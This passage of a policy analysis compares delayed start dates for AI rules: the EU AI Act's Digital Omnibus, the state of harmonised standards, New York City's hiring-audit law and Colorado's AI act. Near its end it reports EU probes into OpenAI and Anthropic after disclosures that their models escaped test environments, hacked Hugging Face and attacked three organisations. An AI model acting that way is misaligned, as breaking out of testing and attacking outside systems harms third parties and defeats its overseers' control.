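| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
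| 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 | 1 June 2028 |
| 1 September 2027, or never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

This design spares companies from having to comply before they have the tools to do so, and it allows an early start if the drafters are quick. But until June 2027, each month's delay in the standards could have postponed the duties for stand-alone systems by a month. Many of the people writing the standards work for companies that will have to follow them, so those companies would have had a reason to delay. The Commission could have weakened that incentive by relying on its own guidelines instead. There is no proof that anyone stalled, although some insiders had suspected that the earlier dispute over quality management suited large companies.

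Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Council and the European Parliament rejected the conditional start and turned the Commission's backstops into fixed dates. Those dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 16 months later than originally planned, and 2 August 2028 for systems in products, 12 months later.

With a fixed date, companies on the committee should want to finish the standard early, because a late one leaves them less time to prepare. This works only if they believe the date won't move, and lawmakers have already postponed the duties once because the standards were late. If a company thinks there is a 30% chance that another late standard would lead to another 12-month postponement, it can expect to gain 3.6 months on average by stalling.

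The choice between the two designs may make little difference to when people get protection. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the standard on logging. If the Commission had waited for that standard and confirmed readiness the same day, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started on 30 November 2027, two days before the fixed date.

### The arguments over the delay

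Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, defended the postponement as a way to have standards and guidelines ready first. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes her as saying it was "not about backing down from the rules", and also notes that large American and European technology companies had lobbied for easier rules. Banks, many of which use AI to decide on loans, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

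Businesses had less reason to like the conditional start, which CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called a moving target because the Commission could have started a six-month countdown at any time. Several governments shared the concern. Denmark and Ireland supported fixed dates in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), and Denmark also wanted the Commission's guidance at least six months before the duties began.

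Denmark had good reason to ask, because the Commission had missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, as National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* reports. Under the final amendment, the Commission is to provide support "in due time". Guidance on how developers should monitor their systems after sale isn't due until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for stand-alone systems start.

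Finland worried that notice of the change itself would come late, and warned that adding new bans to the amendment would push its adoption closer to August 2026. Lawmakers added them anyway, and the EU published the amendment on 24 July. Until then, careful companies had to prepare for a date that would probably move, while companies that did nothing saved money, so another postponement would encourage more companies to wait.

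Civil rights groups, including the European network EDRi, opposed the delay. *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026), published by the compliance template vendor EU AI Act Kit, lists the main objections: discrimination in hiring and policing would remain under-regulated for another 16 months, and companies that had prepared early would be at a disadvantage.

The first objection probably understates the effect, because systems already on the market get a grace period. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) exempts further copies of a high-risk system if the first one was lawfully on the market before the duties start and the design hasn't changed significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements. The exemption rewards companies for launching early and for avoiding redesigns,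 including ones that would make a product safer. Most AI products change often, though, so many may lose the exemption quickly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The Commission estimated that its AI proposal would save €297 million to €433 million. It skipped a formal impact assessment because it saw no policy options worth comparing, although fixed dates were an obvious one. Even if the whole saving came from the 16-month postponement, it would be about €19 million to €27 million a month, or 4 to 6 cents per EU resident. By that measure, the delay was worthwhile only if the duties would have prevented less harm than that each month. That might be true, particularly if companies would have complied badly without standards. But the Commission should have compared the saving with the harm before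 it proposed a delay.

### What else changed with the dates

The amendment also narrowed some duties. An AI system in a product can count as high-risk if it is a safety component, but that term no longer covers software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger people. The amendment moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. More companies can now use simplified documents and lighter quality management.

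The Commission had wanted to stop requiring companies to register AI systems used in sensitive areas if the companies judge them not to be high-risk, but lawmakers kept the requirement and shortened the form. Reopening the law to change a date also gave lawmakers a chance to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

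### Where the standards stand

By December 2026 the EU had cited only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Entered the enquiry stage in May 2026; publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Entered the enquiry stage in May 2026; publication listed for May 2027 |
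| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German public enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026 |

The cybersecurity dates come from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, and the risk management dates come from DIN (2026), the German standards body. A draft in the enquiry stage can still change.

The quality management standard EN 18286 is useful and covers how a company organises its work, such as its documentation and its control over a system's life cycle. But a developer that follows it still doesn't know how accurate a hiring tool has to be, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect when it claims that the standard "changes everything".

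The timetable for the remaining standards is tight. CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 about nine months after its enquiry was due to begin, and it gained legal effect three months later, on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). At the same pace, the risk management standard would gain legal effect around September 2027. Companies would then have about three months to apply it before the duties for stand-alone systems begin, and any further delay would renew the argument for postponing those duties.

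### General-purpose models started on time

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 as planned, although they had no harmonised standard either. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested one. Developers relied instead on the code of practice, which came out 23 days before the duties began. The code gives them a detailed text to follow but no presumption of compliance.

The Commission couldn't fine these developers until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties became binding. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This resembles the provisional requirement discussed earlier, with light enforcement at first and heavier enforcement later.

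Missing standards therefore can't be the whole reason for the high-risk delay. The general-purpose duties were easier to start because they apply to far fewer companies, which can afford large legal teams, and because the Commission enforces them itself. The high-risk duties cover many industries and depend on national authorities that some governments had been slow to appoint.

The Commission may soon make its first serious use of the new enforcement powers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. In the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its models hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude attacked three organisations during testing. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only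 requested information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the replies arrived on 24 November.

The case depends partly on whether the Act covers a model during testing, since it exempts some research. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* cites a Commission official who said the rules don't apply inside the test environment but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. This reading serves the Commission's interests, and some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale. The timing could also matter, because OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, when the duties already applied but the power to fine did not.

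The Commission's questions also covered external evaluation. Both companies have signed the code, so a formal case could show what the Commission considers adequate outside testing. But proceedings can take years and end without a finding, and opening them would not mean that either company broke the law.

### New York City goes first

New York City tried phasing by market with Local Law 144, passed in 2021, which covers automated hiring and promotion tools. Employers may not use such a tool to screen applicants or employees unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same impact ratio that the hiring tool's tester used in Singapore's pilot. The law sets no minimum ratio,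 so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although it might then face a discrimination claim under other laws.

The law was due to apply from 1 January 2023, but the city's consumer and worker protection department was still writing the rules. It postponed enforcement to April and then to 5 July 2023.

The rules also narrowed the law. The city council's text covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. Under the department's definition, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 30% of the weight, an interview 35% and a test 35% wouldn't need an audit, even though the score could decide many close cases.

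For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. Outsiders can't tell which employers broke the law, because an employer doesn't have to publish its reasons for deciding that it is exempt.

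An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that enforcement was weak. The department relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of them. The auditors also reviewed 32 companies in which the department had found one case of non-compliance, and they found at least 17 possible cases.

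Relying on complaints was always likely to fail, because an applicant who never gets a notice may not know that the employer used a tool. The fines are large enough to matter. At up to $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each later day, 30 days of violations could cost an employer $44,000. If an audit cost $20,000 (an invented figure), an employer that thought only about money would pay for one if its chance of getting caught were above 45%, but the actual chance has been close to zero.

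No other US state or city appears to have followed New York City in requiring independent bias audits of hiring tools, although legislators in New Jersey and New York State introduced similar bills. Illinois instead requires employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibits discriminatory uses. New York City's law may still have influenced what auditors offer and what buyers ask for, but that is much harder to measure.

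### Colorado's law before it started

Colorado passed a broader law in May 2024. From 1 February 2026, developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They failed to agree on amendments in spring 2025, so in a special session that August they postponed the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before any company had to comply with the original requirements, they replaced the act with a narrower one, due to start on 1 January 2027. The new act focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge bad outcomes, and it drops the general duty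 of care and the compulsory impact assessments.

Colorado's law accepted risk management based on NIST's existing framework or on ISO/IEC 42001, so it didn't have Europe's problem of missing standards. Critics objected to the cost, the vague duty of care and the burden on small companies, and a finished standard could have addressed only some of these objections. Federal pressure also grew in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that opposed state AI laws and singled out Colorado's.

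### What five start dates can show

| Requirement | Original start | Latest start | Change in the duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | None on this scale |
| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 | Somewhat lighter |
| EU, high-risk systems in products | August 2027 | August 2028 | Narrower scope |
| New York City, hiring tools | January 2023 | July 2023 (enforcement) | Narrower scope |
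| Colorado, high-risk systems | February 2026 | January 2027 | Much narrower |

The two sets of high-risk duties belong to one law and moved together, so the table contains at most four cases. In three of them, lawmakers or regulators postponed and narrowed the requirements. Only New York's law has been in force long enough to measure adoption by ordinary companies, and adoption was very low.

Three out of four cases is weak evidence for a general rule. Even if the cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of phased AI requirements that slip would run from 19% to 99%. The cases are also better known than most because people fought over them, and they are not fully independent because some of the same companies and trade groups lobbied in several places.

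The cases are more useful for testing particular explanations, such as the idea that missing standards cause delays. Europe's duties for general-purpose AI started on time without harmonised standards, and Colorado postponed its law even though suitable standards existed. A missing standard is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a delay. People who want a delay for other reasons can still use it as a respectable argument, and companies that want to comply find it harder to do so.

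Phasing in a requirement may contribute to delay and narrowing, because opponents have time to organise before anyone benefits from it. But regulators can also use that time to find real defects, and to outsiders a sensible correction can look much like a concession. A comparison with requirements that applied almost immediately would help show whether phasing is responsible. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, with no postponement. But legislators had already removed its independent audits to get it passed, so a quick start may just move the narrowing to before the vote.
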